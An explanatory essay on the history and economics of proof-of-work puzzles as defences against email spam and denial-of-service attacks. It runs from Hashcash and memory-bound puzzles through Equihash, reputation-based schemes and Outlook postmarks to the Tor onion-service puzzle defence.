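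The next server gave everyone harder puzzles as it became busier. One attacker with a graphics card could keep it busy, so legitimate clients spent all their processor time on hard puzzles, and the server handled about 15 percent of their requests. Green and colleagues thought a more elaborate version, in which the server first accepts the requests with the hardest solved puzzles, would be even worse. An attacker could solve harder puzzles than everyone else, leaving honest users' computers running at full capacity without getting their requests accepted.

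The two designs that survived both adjusted the difficulty separately for each client. In one, the server gives harder puzzles to any client whose average request rate exceeds a threshold. After an initial spike, a single attacker never got above about 135 requests per five seconds, and the server handled 85 to 95 percent of legitimate clients' requests. With five attackers, that share fell to between 50 and 80 percent. The other design, kaPoW, gives each client one puzzle per time interval instead of one per request. The difficulty rises exponentially for clients that send too many requests and falls only slowly when they stop. Attackers were locked out until their puzzles became easy enough, then were soon locked out again. Legitimate clients solved one trivial puzzle every ten seconds and had about 80 percent of their requests served. Overall, Green and colleagues put service at roughly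 60 percent of the ideal for the first design and 75 percent for kaPoW.

Both designs have to recognise returning clients, which they do mainly by internet address. That works against five attackers, but a botnet with 100,000 addresses could keep each one below the threshold, so its puzzles would stay easy. The protection comes mostly from the server's record of who has asked for what, which the server could also use to refuse requests without any puzzle.

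### Making everyone wait for memory

Memory-bound puzzles narrow the gap by making every sender wait for main memory. On the five machines that Abadi and colleagues tested, from a pocket computer to a server, clock speeds differed by a factor of 12 and memory read times by a factor of 4.2. Processors normally avoid waiting for main memory by keeping recently used data in a small, fast cache, so the puzzle has to require reads from unpredictable places in a table too big for the cache.

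Abadi and colleagues' puzzle works like this:

1. The recipient picks a secret number and applies a scrambling function to it 2,048 times, mixing in the step number each time. The sender gets the final number and a short checksum of the whole sequence.
2. The sender has to work backwards to the secret number. Reversing a step by calculation is slow, so the sender's program builds a table that lists, for every output of the function, the inputs that lead to it.
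3. Some outputs have several possible inputs, so the way back branches into a tree. The program follows one branch after another until a sequence matches the checksum.

For k steps, the tree has about k²/2 entries, and the sender explores half of them on average. With 2,048 steps, the sender makes about a million memory lookups, while the recipient applied the function only 2,048 times. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, so the sender can't fetch a whole branch at once.

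In tests, Hashcash took 17.5 times as long on the slowest machine as on the fastest, while the memory-bound puzzle took 4.5 times as long. A $600 desktop slightly outperformed a $3,000 server on the memory-bound puzzle and gave the most work per dollar on both puzzles, so attackers would have done best to buy the same computers as everyone else.

Dwork and colleagues soon found that a sender could use the cache to reverse a step with about four forward calculations, without accessing main memory. This shortcut helps only if four calculations take less time than one memory lookup, but processors were getting faster much more quickly than memory was. To keep up, designers would have to make the function slower, which would also make checking slower.

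One proposed puzzle uses a table of about four million random numbers, which no formula can generate. The sender's program takes a walk of 2,048 steps through the table, and each number it reads helps determine where it looks next. It then hashes the result, and if the hash doesn't end in enough zeros, it starts another walk. With 15 zeros required, the sender needs about 33,000 walks on average, while the recipient repeats only the successful one. The slowest of the ten machines tested, a set-top box, took 4.6 times as long as the fastest on this puzzle, compared with 43 times on Hashcash.

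The recipient needed the same 16-megabyte table as the sender, which was a lot for a mobile phone in 2003. Instead, the sender could attach proof that the table entries were genuine, but the simplest method would add 200 to 400 kilobytes to every message. A more compact method would add about five kilobytes but require the sender to store a large set of signatures. Abadi and colleagues assumed that senders had at least 32 megabytes of available memory, more than some pocket computers had, and warned that the puzzle could slow down other programs by pushing their data out of the cache. Dwork and colleagues concluded that small devices would need a service to do the computing for them.

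They also wondered whether it was desirable for all processors to solve the puzzle equally fast. If a very cheap processor is as quick as a supercomputer, a spammer can buy a roomful of cheap processors. Back (2003), in *Microsoft publicly announces Penny Black PoW postage project*, inferred that a basic 8-bit processor with fast memory might undercut ordinary computers by more than custom Hashcash hardware would, though he wasn't sure this was right.

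### Equihash, and the chips that followed

Nobody put these early memory puzzles to practical use. In *Equihash*, Biryukov and Khovratovich attribute this to the puzzles being slow with large amounts of memory and needing as much memory to check as to solve. The digital currency Litecoin, for example, uses a memory-hungry function called scrypt, but with only 128 kilobytes so that checking stays fast. That is little enough memory for custom chips, which now mine Litecoin 100 times as efficiently as an ordinary processor.

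Equihash, first published in 2016, needs a lot of memory to solve and almost none to check. In one of its recommended settings, the solver hashes about 34 million inputs to get strings of 144 bits each. It must find 32 strings that cancel out, meaning that in every position an even number of them have a 1. The solver sorts the list, finds pairs that agree in the first 24 bits, and combines each pair so that those bits become zero. It then repeats the process with the combined strings and the next 24 bits. In the fifth and last round, a pair must agree in all 48 remaining bits. The verifier only has to hash the 32 chosen inputs and check that the resulting strings cancel in the prescribed order.

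This setting takes 700 megabytes of memory and 15 seconds on a 2.1 GHz processor, and the proof is 120 bytes long. Someone with half the memory would need to do about a thousand times as much computing. Parallel processors help only as far as the memory can supply them with data. The fastest memory on graphics cards moved data about 30 times as fast as ordinary desktop memory, so Biryukov and Khovratovich estimated that off-the-shelf hardware could gain at most a 30-fold advantage.

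Zcash, a digital currency that hides payment details, adopted Equihash with different settings that made the puzzles quicker to solve. In May 2018 the chip maker Bitmain announced a custom machine for it, as reported in CoinDesk's *Bitmain's Latest Crypto ASIC Can Mine Zcash* (2018). Prospective miners must now use custom chips, according to Zcash.

Those chips could not handle stricter settings, because the solver's memory no longer fit inside them. Bai and colleagues then designed a solver for any setting, in which a small custom chip sorts and combines data stored in ordinary memory chips. They chose not to build it because someone could use it for attacks, but they simulated its main components and projected that it would be at least ten times as energy-efficient as the best graphics cards. That advantage is far smaller than the 46,000-fold one for SHA-256, though it would be larger against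 someone with an old laptop.

The chip designer David Vorick, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2018), thinks engineers will always find a way to make custom hardware beat general-purpose hardware, whatever the algorithm. Openwall, a computer security project, agrees, provided there is enough demand to pay for the specialisation. Cryptocurrencies worth billions of dollars create that demand. Spam in 2008 earned so little that an email puzzle with its own function might never have attracted a chip maker, and graphics cards would have been the realistic threat.

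Equihash can also run with 2.5 megabytes in a quarter of a second, which any phone could manage. But so little memory fits easily on a chip, so a puzzle that suits phones tends to suit custom hardware as well. (Equi-X, a small relative of Equihash that the Tor anonymity network uses, tries to get around this by favouring ordinary processors.)

### What does a stolen computer cost?

All these designs try to equalise the cost of solving a puzzle among people who pay for their own equipment. Biryukov and Khovratovich concede that "botnets remain a problem", although some owners of infected computers might notice that a gigabyte of their memory was in use.

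Botnets are still about as large as the million machines in Laurie and Clayton's calculation. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, estimated in March 2026 that the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets had between one and four million compromised devices. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) cites the US Justice Department's figure of more than three million for these two and two others. Most of the devices were video recorders, cameras and home routers. Authorities disrupted all four botnets in March.

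A thief pays almost nothing for the computing and could probably use it to solve puzzles while still earning money from attacks and proxy services. These botnets mainly sold attack traffic. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) describes operators renting out access through Telegram and Discord, and StormWall's *The Real Cost of a DDoS Attack* estimates that attacking an unprotected site for a day to a week costs $30 to $200. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found that Aisuru's operators had also begun renting devices to proxy services, whose customers send their traffic through other people's home connections. Both businesses mainly use a device's network connection, while puzzles use its processor.

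Mining cryptocurrency competes more directly with solving puzzles, because both need the processor. *Cryptominers' Anatomy* (Dahan, 2025) describes how Akamai shut down a mining operation by submitting bad results until the network banned the operation. SecurityBrief reports that one such botnet made 3.3 million hashes a second and earned an estimated $26,000 a year. Suppose an infected computer contributes 1,000 hashes a second, a modest rate for Monero, which people can still mine on ordinary processors. It would earn $7.88 a year, or 2.16 cents a day. Laurie and Clayton's spammer paid about 46 times as much, roughly $1 a day, to own and run a machine.

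IBTimes UK's *DDoS-for-hire service now advertising renting out a 400,000 bot-strong Mirai botnet* reports an older, still lower price of $3,000 to $4,000 for 50,000 devices for two weeks, or about half a cent per device per day. However, these were mostly weak devices, and the example rental allowed attacks of only an hour at a time.

The table uses the mining estimate to price a million messages.

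| Puzzle time | Machines bought and run at $1 a day | Stolen machines, mining income given up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $12 | $0.25 |
| 10 seconds | $116 | $2.50 |
| 43.2 seconds | $500 | $11 |
| 346 seconds | $4,005 | $86 |

At Storm's revenue of about $8 per million messages, a spammer who paid for machines would lose money if the puzzle took more than two-thirds of a second. A spammer with stolen machines would earn more from mining if the puzzle took more than about half a minute. A half-minute puzzle still allows about 2,700 emails per machine per day, a headroom of about 46. Laurie and Clayton found a headroom of only 4 because they treated stolen machines as free and wanted to hold spam to 1 percent of legitimate mail.

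But Storm's pharmacy earned unusually little. Spam delivery sold for almost $80 per million messages in 2008, and at that price the thief would keep sending until the puzzle took more than five minutes, which makes the headroom about 4.5. These estimates compare spam prices from 2008 with mining income from 2025, so they are only a rough guide. Mining income also varies a lot. Akamai's *Cryptominers' Anatomy* describes an attacker who had averaged 300 Monero coins a year since 2018, worth about $45,000 at $150 each and twice that at $300.

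For plain hash puzzles, stealing computers may not be worthwhile. The rented server with eight graphics cards costs $72 to $132 a day and makes as many tries as 17,000 of the desktop processors in Bai and colleagues' comparison. By the estimate above, 17,000 stolen computers could earn about $370 a day from mining, which an attacker would give up by using them for puzzles. But they might be a few times faster at SHA-1 than at Bitcoin's function, in which case the two options would cost about the same.

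A puzzle that resists graphics cards removes the cheap rental option and makes stolen computers more attractive. Biryukov and Khovratovich mention the argument that reducing the advantage of custom chips could encourage botnets. Weak devices also become more useful to attackers. Suppose the speed gap between a hijacked camera or router and a modern workstation is the same as the gap between the slowest and fastest machines in Dwork and colleagues' tests. Three million such devices would then solve Hashcash as fast as about 70,000 workstations, but they would solve the memory-bound puzzle as fast as about 650,000. A puzzle that needed 700 megabytes of memory would exclude most of these devices, but also the cheapest phones that honest users own.

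No puzzle design can remove the advantage of using computers that someone else pays for, because a solution doesn't show whose computer did the work. If an honest person's laptop can solve the puzzle in ten seconds, so can an identical laptop under a thief's control. Making the puzzle harder raises the cost for both, but the thief still gives up only the income the laptop could have earned elsewhere. That income depends on the price of Monero, which the laptop could mine instead, and on the market for attacks. The puzzle's designer controls neither, and the income could fall almost to zero if mining stopped being profitable.

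## Could reputation have rescued email puzzles, and what limited spam instead?

A stolen laptop sending spam solves puzzles as fast as a laptop sending legitimate mail, but their sending records differ. In *Proof of Work can Work* (2006), Debin Liu and L. Jean Camp of Indiana University proposed setting each sender's puzzle difficulty by their record, so that a puzzle would take a spammer almost six minutes and someone with a record of clean mail much less. They took their numbers from the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper: 75 legitimate emails per machine per day, and 346 seconds per email to stop spam from stolen machines. They dropped only the assumption that everyone has to solve the same puzzle.

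Anti-spam companies already kept records of which internet addresses sent spam. One of them, CipherTrust, had found that about 50 million addresses sent 70 percent of all email. The other 30 percent came from addresses it had not seen before, and more than 95 percent of that mail was spam or malicious. Liu and Camp therefore require the full amount of computation from every new address and let it earn a reduction. A spammer gains nothing by replacing a machine that has a bad record with a new one, because the new one must also do the full amount of computation.

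### A price that changes gradually

In Liu and Camp's first model, each sender has a reputation score s between 0 and 100, and each email takes 350 − 3s seconds of computing. A newcomer pays 350 seconds and a sender with a perfect score pays 50. The first week goes like this:

1. Over the first 50 emails, the score climbs to 100 and the price falls to 50 seconds.
2. The price stays there until the 75th email, the average machine's output for a day.
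3. After that the score falls again, and by the 525th email (a week at the average rate) the sender is back at the full price.
4. The full price applies up to the 1,750th email, which is a week at 250 a day. A machine that gets this far without trouble has passed the test.

If a filter flags an email as spam, the sender's score drops. A second flag puts the sender on a blacklist.

Liu and Camp report an average of about 13 seconds per email for a normal sender's first 525 emails, and about 317 seconds for a sender who has one email flagged and sends all 1,750. The 13-second figure can't be right, because the puzzle time never falls below 50 seconds. If the puzzle time changes linearly between the points above, the first 525 emails average about 193 seconds each.

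The 317-second figure is plausible, but it comes mostly from the number of emails sent and has little to do with spam. The same calculation gives 303 seconds for someone who sends 1,750 emails without a single flag. An honest firm that sends 250 emails a day would therefore need nearly as much computing time in its first week as a spammer.

The gradual model also assumes that the filter never makes a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of legitimate emails, someone who sent 525 of them in a week would have a 97 percent chance of getting at least two false flags, enough to be blacklisted.

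### Fourteen expensive emails

Their second model is simpler and allows for filter errors. A new sender must compute for 350 seconds to send each of the first 14 emails and for 10 seconds to send each one after that. Whenever the filter flags an email, the sender's next 14 take 350 seconds each. Liu and Camp assumed a filter that catches 98 to 99 percent of spam and wrongly flags about 1 percent of honest mail, as vendors claimed at the time. In their simulation, spammers needed an average of 349 seconds per email and honest senders needed 52.

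An honest sender's email takes 350 seconds of computation if the filter flagged any of the 14 before it, and 10 seconds otherwise. The chance that it flagged none of them is 0.99^14, or about 87 percent, so the average is 0.13 × 350 + 0.87 × 10, or roughly 55 seconds.

At 52 seconds per email, an honest sender's machine could send about 1,660 emails a day, up from 250 with a uniform puzzle. The shop that confirms 10,000 orders a day would need about six computers instead of 40.

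But people whose mail the filter wrongly flags face much more computing than the average. If the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of honest mail, someone who sends 75 emails a day has a 53 percent chance of at least one false flag each day (1 − 0.99^75). Each flag means 82 minutes of computing for the next 14 emails. In a follow-up with a ten-email penalty, Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, found that honest senders averaged 10 seconds of computing if the filter made no false alarms and about 42 seconds if it made 1 percent. At that error rate, the filter's mistakes caused about three-quarters of honest senders' computing time.

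### If the filter is that good, why not reject the mail?

A filter that catches 99 percent of spam could reject it without making anyone solve a puzzle. Liu and Camp accepted an estimate of 32 billion spams a day. Rejecting 98 to 99 percent of them would leave 320 to 640 million, not far above the 250 million that Laurie and Clayton were willing to tolerate.

Liu and Camp's follow-up partly answers this, because their scheme still works with a much worse filter. Once the filter detects one spam email, the sender must solve a hard puzzle for each of the next ten emails, so a spammer who sends continuously rarely gets an easy one. The table shows their simulated average solving times when hard puzzles take 410 seconds and easy ones take 10, along with the daily limit each average implies.

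| Spam the filter catches | Spam that would get past the filter alone | Spammer's average puzzle time | Spams per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 410 seconds | 211 |
| 60% | 40% | 385 seconds | 224 |
| 30% | 70% | 334 seconds | 259 |

Combined with puzzles, a filter that missed 70 percent of spam could limit each stolen machine to about 259 spams a day, even though it would be nearly useless for rejecting mail. Liu and Camp note that some filter vendors accept missing more spam in order never to discard a real message. Such a lenient filter would suit their scheme best. If the false alarm rate were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, puzzles would take honest senders about 14 seconds on average, and the person with 75 emails a day would be falsely flagged about once every two weeks. That looks tolerable, if the records are reliable and everybody uses them.

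### Borrowing someone else's reputation

Spammers would try to get around the records. John Levine, who writes the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, replied in *Another try at proof-of-work e-postage* (2006) that they probably had many infected machines in reserve. A useful reputation system has to pool reports from many recipients, so spammers could probably query it too and send from the machines with good records. People had told him that spammers already switched machines when a blocklist caught one.

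With a 99 percent filter, a machine with a clean record would send only about one spam with an easy puzzle before the filter flagged it. A million machines used this way once a day would send about a million such spams, which is very few. But the next 14 emails from each machine's owner would take 82 minutes. Levine thought this would be enough to make the scheme fail, since spammers only had to "provoke a chorus of complaints". He also said that Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented email puzzles, had agreed in a conversation with him that infected machines had made the puzzles unusable.

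Slow detection would also help spammers. The simulation flags each spam before the sender solves the puzzle for the next one, but Liu's *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* describes detecting an infected machine within several minutes. At ten seconds per email, each minute of delay allows six more spams with easy puzzles.

Keeping records also takes away part of what made Hashcash attractive, because the recipient has to look up the sender before knowing whether the stamp is big enough. Liu compares this to the difference between cash and a credit card. Microsoft's Penny Black, a research project, gave each user an account and had a trusted server issue a ticket for every email, which the recipient's software then checked with the server. Liu warned that this could show Microsoft who was writing to whom, even inside other companies, and thought that no competitor would want to hand over such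 information. (Green and colleagues' best designs also needed a record of each client, but there a single server could keep it.)

### Charging only for suspicious mail

A year after Liu and Camp, Paul Gardner-Stephen of Flinders University proposed a way to use puzzles without keeping records of senders. *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes requiring a puzzle only for messages that look like spam. The receiving server reads the whole message and runs its usual filter. If the message seems clean, the server accepts it. Otherwise, it replies with a puzzle that takes about an hour to solve, and accepts the message only when the sender returns the solution.

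He has a good reason not to simply reject the mail. A filter that rejects messages has to be lenient, because nobody wants to lose a real message over a 5 percent chance that it is spam. A filter that only requires work can be much stricter, because the sender of a real message can still get it through.

Gardner-Stephen assumed that the filter was right 99.9 percent of the time, as some developers had reported. Honest senders would then face the one-hour puzzle once in a thousand emails, an average of 3.6 seconds per email. They could send about 24,000 emails per computer per day, while spammers could send 24. He estimated that ten million stolen computers would be limited to 24 million spams a day, but ten million times 24 is 240 million. That is still slightly under Laurie and Clayton's target, even with ten times as many stolen machines as they assumed.

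The limit of 24 applies only to messages for which the spammer solves the puzzle, though, and a spammer can ignore the puzzle and go on to the next recipient. A machine that sends 21,000 emails a day, like those at the British provider, would get about 21 of them past a filter that catches 99.9 percent of spam without solving any puzzles, and about 1,050 past one that catches 95 percent. Gardner-Stephen suggested that servers temporarily block machines that keep declining puzzles or resubmitting reworded versions of a message. That would help, but each server receives only its own share of the traffic, and a botnet can spread its mail over many machines.

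In this scheme, solving the puzzle is mostly a way to appeal against the filter's decision. That could be valuable to someone whose invoice looks like spam, but it doesn't stop the spam that the filter misses. The scheme also needs a new command in the protocol that mail servers use, and Gardner-Stephen thought that most servers on the internet would have to take part for it to be fully effective. Until then, servers would make senders with older software wait a long time instead of giving them a puzzle.

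### Stamps in SpamAssassin and Outlook

People deployed email puzzles, but in a much weaker form than these proposals. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter for mail servers, could check Hashcash stamps. *Mail::SpamAssassin::Plugin::Hashcash* describes a valid stamp as a bonus for the message. The filter accepted stamps only for addresses that users had listed in its settings, so a recipient who ran SpamAssassin might still give a stamp no credit.

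In 2010, Ted Zlatanov asked on emacs-devel, the mailing list for developers of the text editor Emacs, whether anyone used Hashcash. He said it had seemed like a good idea but "hasn't taken off". One user replied that he stamped his outgoing mail and gave credit to incoming mail that carried stamps.

SpamAssassin's developers decided to drop HashCash support nine years later. On 26 June 2019, in *Remove HashCash support from trunk*, Krohns (2019) proposed deleting it from the development version and doubted that anyone had used it even 15 years before. Two colleagues agreed, a third said he didn't know what it did, and Krohns removed it the same day. The code stayed in the older 3.4 series. The next major version, 4.0.0, came out in December 2022, according to Apache SpamAssassin.

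Microsoft had a far better chance of getting people to use puzzles because it made both a popular mail program and a popular mail server. Its version, the Email Postmark, was on by default in Outlook 2007, according to Office Watch's *Postmarking your email in Outlook*, and most users would not have noticed the short delay. Exchange Server 2007 rated each incoming message from 0 to 9 for how likely it was to be spam. Microsoft's *Content Filtering* explains that a valid postmark lowered the rating, while a missing or invalid one left it unchanged.

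Outlook 2010 no longer made postmarks. Neither Microsoft's *Changes in Outlook 2010 (for IT pros)* nor its *Discontinued features and modified functionality in Outlook 2010* gives a reason. Server support lasted longer, and Microsoft's *Anti-spam stamps*, written for Exchange 2013, still describes the marker for a solved postmark.

### Why nobody gained by going first

Both systems could only reward messages for carrying stamps. Rejecting all unstamped mail, as Back had imagined recipients doing in 1997, would have blocked almost every real message. Because a missing stamp didn't count against a message, spammers could ignore stamps.

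A stamp helped an honest sender only if the recipient's filter would otherwise have wrongly flagged the message and the recipient checked stamps. If filters wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest mail and 5 percent of recipients checked stamps, a stamp would keep at most one honest message in 2,000 from being flagged. Recipients also had little reason to start checking when hardly any of their mail carried stamps.

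Recipients also couldn't make the bonus very large. By the earlier estimate, a spammer using stolen machines would give up about 25 cents in mining income for every million one-second stamps, so a stamp that reliably got mail past a filter would have been worth the cost.

Liu and Camp admit that their model, like every other analysis of email puzzles at the time, assumes everyone adopts the system at once. Liu suggested that low adoption might be one reason puzzles had not worked in practice. He pointed out that related methods, such as asking unknown senders to answer a challenge before their mail goes through, had not reduced global spam either. Putting puzzles into widely used software was not enough to start a universal scheme with reputation, so experience in practice doesn't show whether such a scheme would have worked.

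A large enough email provider could have made senders adopt puzzles, as Gmail later did with authentication. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to authenticate them. Senders had a reason to comply because Gmail could refuse their mail. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains newly set up authentication in the first sixty days of 2024.

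### What limited spam instead

Authentication lets a recipient check whether a message comes from the domain it claims to come from. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature. DMARC links these checks to the sender address that the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner specify what recipients should do with messages that fail. Google explains in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that many bulk senders had not configured their systems properly, and that attackers were hiding among them.

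Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists the current rules. Bulk senders need all three kinds of authentication, and their advertising must include a one-click way to unsubscribe. They should keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1 percent. At 0.3 percent, which is 15 complaints for 5,000 messages, they lose access to Google's help with delivery problems, and less of their mail is likely to reach the inbox. Google counts all mail from one main domain together, so a firm can't avoid the rules by splitting its mail among subdomains. Since November 2025, Google has been enforcing the rules more strictly, including by rejecting messages.

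Under these rules, Google lets heavy senders, such as shops and hospitals, send as much email as they like, provided that they identify themselves and few recipients complain. Signing a message takes very little computing, so unlike a puzzle, it adds little work as volume grows.

Authenticated mail can still be spam, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it correctly, or use somebody else's. Kaspersky (2026) describes fraudsters who abused OpenAI's team invitations to send spam from genuine OpenAI addresses. Google's requirements reduced unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65 percent, according to Google figures cited by Valimail, but this does not mean that spam fell by 65 percent.

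Blocklists target the machines and domains instead. They caught most of Cutwail's infected computers within hours. Recipients could use a list without waiting for senders to change anything, which was not possible with puzzles. Such lists are still in use. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Spam Activity* (2026) draws its quarterly statistics from three of them, Spamhaus, SURBL and Invaluement.

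Learned filters have the same advantage. Engineers train them on examples of spam and honest mail, and users supply new examples whenever they report a message. These reports improve the filter, while a hash puzzle gets weaker as spammers' hardware gets faster. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, says that a language model trained for Gmail on spam, phishing and malware blocks 20 percent more spam than before and reviews a thousand times as many user reports each day. Wen, a product manager at Google, doesn't explain how the company measured this.

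Another approach was to block the payments that funded spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues followed links from spam to the shops it advertised, placed more than a hundred orders, and recorded which banks received the card payments. Three banks handled the payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A shop can replace a blocked web address quickly and cheaply, but finding another bank to accept its card payments takes days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that the banks that issue customers' cards refuse to settle payments for spam-advertised goods.

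A puzzle would have required computation for each of the Storm campaign's nearly 350 million emails, but the spammers could have done most of it on other people's computers. Pressure on a bank would have affected only the campaign's 28 sales, but those were its whole income, and a botnet would not have helped the spammers open a merchant account. The 2011 study identified this weak point but did not test how much spam would disappear if banks acted on it. Such pressure also works only against spam that sells something by card, so it would not stop a fraudster who asks for a bank transfer or a password.

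### How much spam is left?

Spam made up 44.99 percent of global email traffic in 2025, according to Kaspersky. Brightmail estimated 65 percent for mid-2004, and Liu and Camp cite estimates of up to 80 percent for 2006. Different companies produced these figures from their own customers' mail, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Nobody can say how much each measure contributed either, because providers introduced them together and spammers moved to other channels in the same years.

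Far less spam reaches people than is sent. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly ten million spam emails a minute. That is about 14 billion a day. If Gmail misses one in a thousand, about 14 million get through daily, or one for each of its 2.5 billion users every six months or so. Many people will think they get more than that. Google can't count spam that neither its filter nor its users recognise, and some of what people call spam is advertising they once agreed to receive.

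Companies also provide indirect evidence. Microsoft (2026) tested other vendors' filters on top of its own product, Defender, from February to April 2026. They increased the amount of spam caught by 0.28 percent on average, and the amount of promotional and bulk mail caught by almost 17 percent. The extra filters found little additional spam, although they may miss some of the same spam that Defender misses.

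If 45 percent of email is spam and a provider blocks 99.9 percent of it, as Google claims to, the spam that gets through equals about 0.08 percent of the volume of legitimate mail, roughly a twelfth of Laurie and Clayton's 1 percent target. Even if Google's figure is too high and the true rate is 99 percent, the result is 0.8 percent, still below the target.

However, spam still makes up almost half of all email because it remains cheap to send. Puzzles would have made the sender do the work, whereas filtering leaves it to the recipient's provider, which has to receive or refuse each message and keep retraining the filter as spammers adapt. Large providers can afford this because checking one more email costs them very little.

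## Do puzzles work better against denial-of-service attacks?

A mail provider has to keep out nearly all spam every day, whereas a server under attack only has to keep serving its real visitors until the attack stops. The server can process many junk requests as long as it has capacity left for real visitors. The operator can switch the puzzle off when there is no attack. The site stays reachable if each visitor can briefly do more work per request than the attacker, even if the attack remains profitable.

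Suppose an attacker controls M computers, and the server handles r requests a second, starting with those that carry the most work. To fill every place, the attacker has to solve r puzzles a second, which leaves at most M/r seconds of computer time for each puzzle. A visitor with a similar computer gets in by working slightly longer than that. If the server handles 250 requests a second, an attacker with 500 computers forces visitors to work for two seconds, and one with 100,000 forces them to work for almost seven minutes.

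Laurie and Clayton's figure of 346 seconds per email comes from the same calculation, dividing a million stolen machines by about 2,900 tolerated spams a second. Email users would have faced such a puzzle for every message, while a visitor to a site under attack solves only one. But if a million machines attacked a single server, each visitor's computer would have to work for over an hour.

### Booking every table in the restaurant

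In *Client Puzzles* (1999), Ari Juels and John Brainard of RSA Laboratories proposed puzzles to prevent denial-of-service attacks that use up a server's supply of connections. In the slides for their talk, they compare the attacker to a saboteur who keeps phoning a restaurant to reserve tables under names like "Mr. Smith" until none are left for real customers.

Their main example is the SYN flood, which exploits the way computers open a connection under TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. The client sends a short request, and the server sets aside some memory, replies, and waits for the client to confirm. The attacker sends thousands of requests and never confirms, so the server's memory fills up. The internet provider Panix suffered such an attack in September 1996.

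In Juels and Brainard's scheme, a server gives out small puzzles only when it is under attack, according to an excerpt from their abstract on the Firewall Wizards mailing list. Their patent, *Cryptographic countermeasures against connection depletion attacks* (Juels and Brainard, 2007), adds a time limit for solving the puzzle, so an attacker can't collect many puzzles and work through them slowly.

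A contributor to the mailing list wondered what puzzles would add to SYN cookies, an existing defence in which the server stores nothing until the client confirms the connection. *A multi-layer framework for puzzle-based denial-of-service defense* (Wang and Reiter, 2007) explains that SYN cookies work against requests with forged return addresses, but the computers in a botnet can use their real addresses and confirm every connection. The paper also notes that a computer using the 1999 design could not communicate with one that didn't.

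### Bidding with computation

A server's operator can't tell in advance how hard the puzzles should be, because the operator doesn't know how much computing power an attacker has. *Defending against denial-of-service attacks with puzzle auctions* (Wang and Reiter, 2003) proposes letting clients choose the difficulty of their own puzzles.

A client sends its first request without a puzzle. If the server rejects it, the client solves an easy puzzle and tries again, then a harder one, until it gets in or reaches the most work its user allows. When the server's queue is full, a request with a harder puzzle replaces one with an easier puzzle. Each extra zero bit a puzzle requires doubles the work, so if a client adds one bit at a time, its failed attempts combined take less work than the one that succeeds. Economists call this kind of scheme an all-pay auction, because losing bidders don't get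 their bids back.

In this scheme, visitors do only slightly more work than the attacker can match, and none when the server has room. Wang and Reiter also hoped that puzzles would expose botnets. Attack programs usually avoid disturbing the computers they run on, but a computer solving hard puzzles might become slow enough for its owner to notice and remove the program. They acknowledged that the auction can't help if the attacker fills the server's network connection, because no bids arrive.

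Most ordinary websites didn't adopt puzzles. *Onions Got Puzzled* (Lee, Kim and Kang, 2025) suggests that one reason is that puzzles put the burden on legitimate visitors, who dislike even a few seconds of delay, while other defences put it on the operator. A 2016 standard added puzzles to a protocol for setting up encrypted connections, but the addition wasn't widely adopted.

### Why Tor needed puzzles

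The Tor network hides who is visiting a site by sending traffic through a chain of volunteer-run servers called relays. An onion service is a site inside Tor that also hides its own location. Whistleblowers and journalists use onion services to exchange documents, for example through SecureDrop.

To reach an onion service, a visitor's software chooses a relay as a meeting point and sends the service an introduction request through another relay. The service then builds its own encrypted path to the meeting point. In *A First Take at PoW Over Introduction Circuits*, Kadianakis, Perry and colleagues (2020) found that a service took about a quarter of a millisecond to receive a request and 5.5 milliseconds to handle it completely. An attacker can send requests with little computation and leave most of the work to the service.

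An ordinary website can count the requests from each internet address and block the busiest ones. An onion service doesn't receive its visitors' addresses, so it can't distinguish a thousand visitors from one attacker sending a thousand requests. The relays that forward introduction requests can limit the total number, but this also blocks legitimate visitors.

Lee and colleagues explain why the other usual defences don't work either. A service can show a visitor a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) only after it has built the path, and building the path is the step that needs protecting. Adding servers quickly is difficult without weakening anonymity, and accepting more connections would increase the load on the rest of the network. A few extra seconds also matter less to Tor's visitors, because connecting to an onion service already takes about 10 seconds, compared with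 two or three for an ordinary site.

### How the defence works

The Tor Project released its puzzle defence in August 2023. It combines an auction with a suggested bid. The Tor Project's *Common protocol* describes the steps.

1. The service publishes a random seed and a suggested effort, which visitors' software reads before connecting. In normal times the suggested effort is zero, and nobody has to solve anything.
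2. During an attack, the visitor's software chooses an effort, normally the suggested one, and looks for a solution. The solution is valid only for this service, this seed and this effort.
3. The software sends the solution along with the introduction request. The service rejects invalid and reused solutions and puts the other requests in a queue. A request without a solution counts as zero effort.
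4. The service handles the requests with the highest effort first. If several have the same effort, it takes the oldest.
5. Every five minutes, the service adjusts the suggested effort. If the queue shows signs of congestion, the effort goes up. If the queue is almost empty, the effort falls by a third.

When the service raises the effort, it normally sets it to the total effort of all the requests it received divided by the number it handled. This is the same calculation as M/r, with the work that clients have submitted in place of the number of computers.

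*Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services* (pavel, 2023) says that a puzzle initially takes 5 to 30 milliseconds, depending on the computer, and can rise to about a minute in a heavy attack. It also says that solving the puzzle proves a user is genuine and not a bot, which is wrong because bots can solve puzzles too. The Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ* more accurately describes the defence as a way to prioritise effort, not to verify users.

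A developer known as tevador designed the puzzle, Equi-X, for Tor. The service has to check solutions very quickly, because otherwise an attacker could overwhelm it with false ones. Kadianakis and colleagues calculated that a service could receive about 3,800 requests a second if checking took no time, but only 97 if each check took ten milliseconds.

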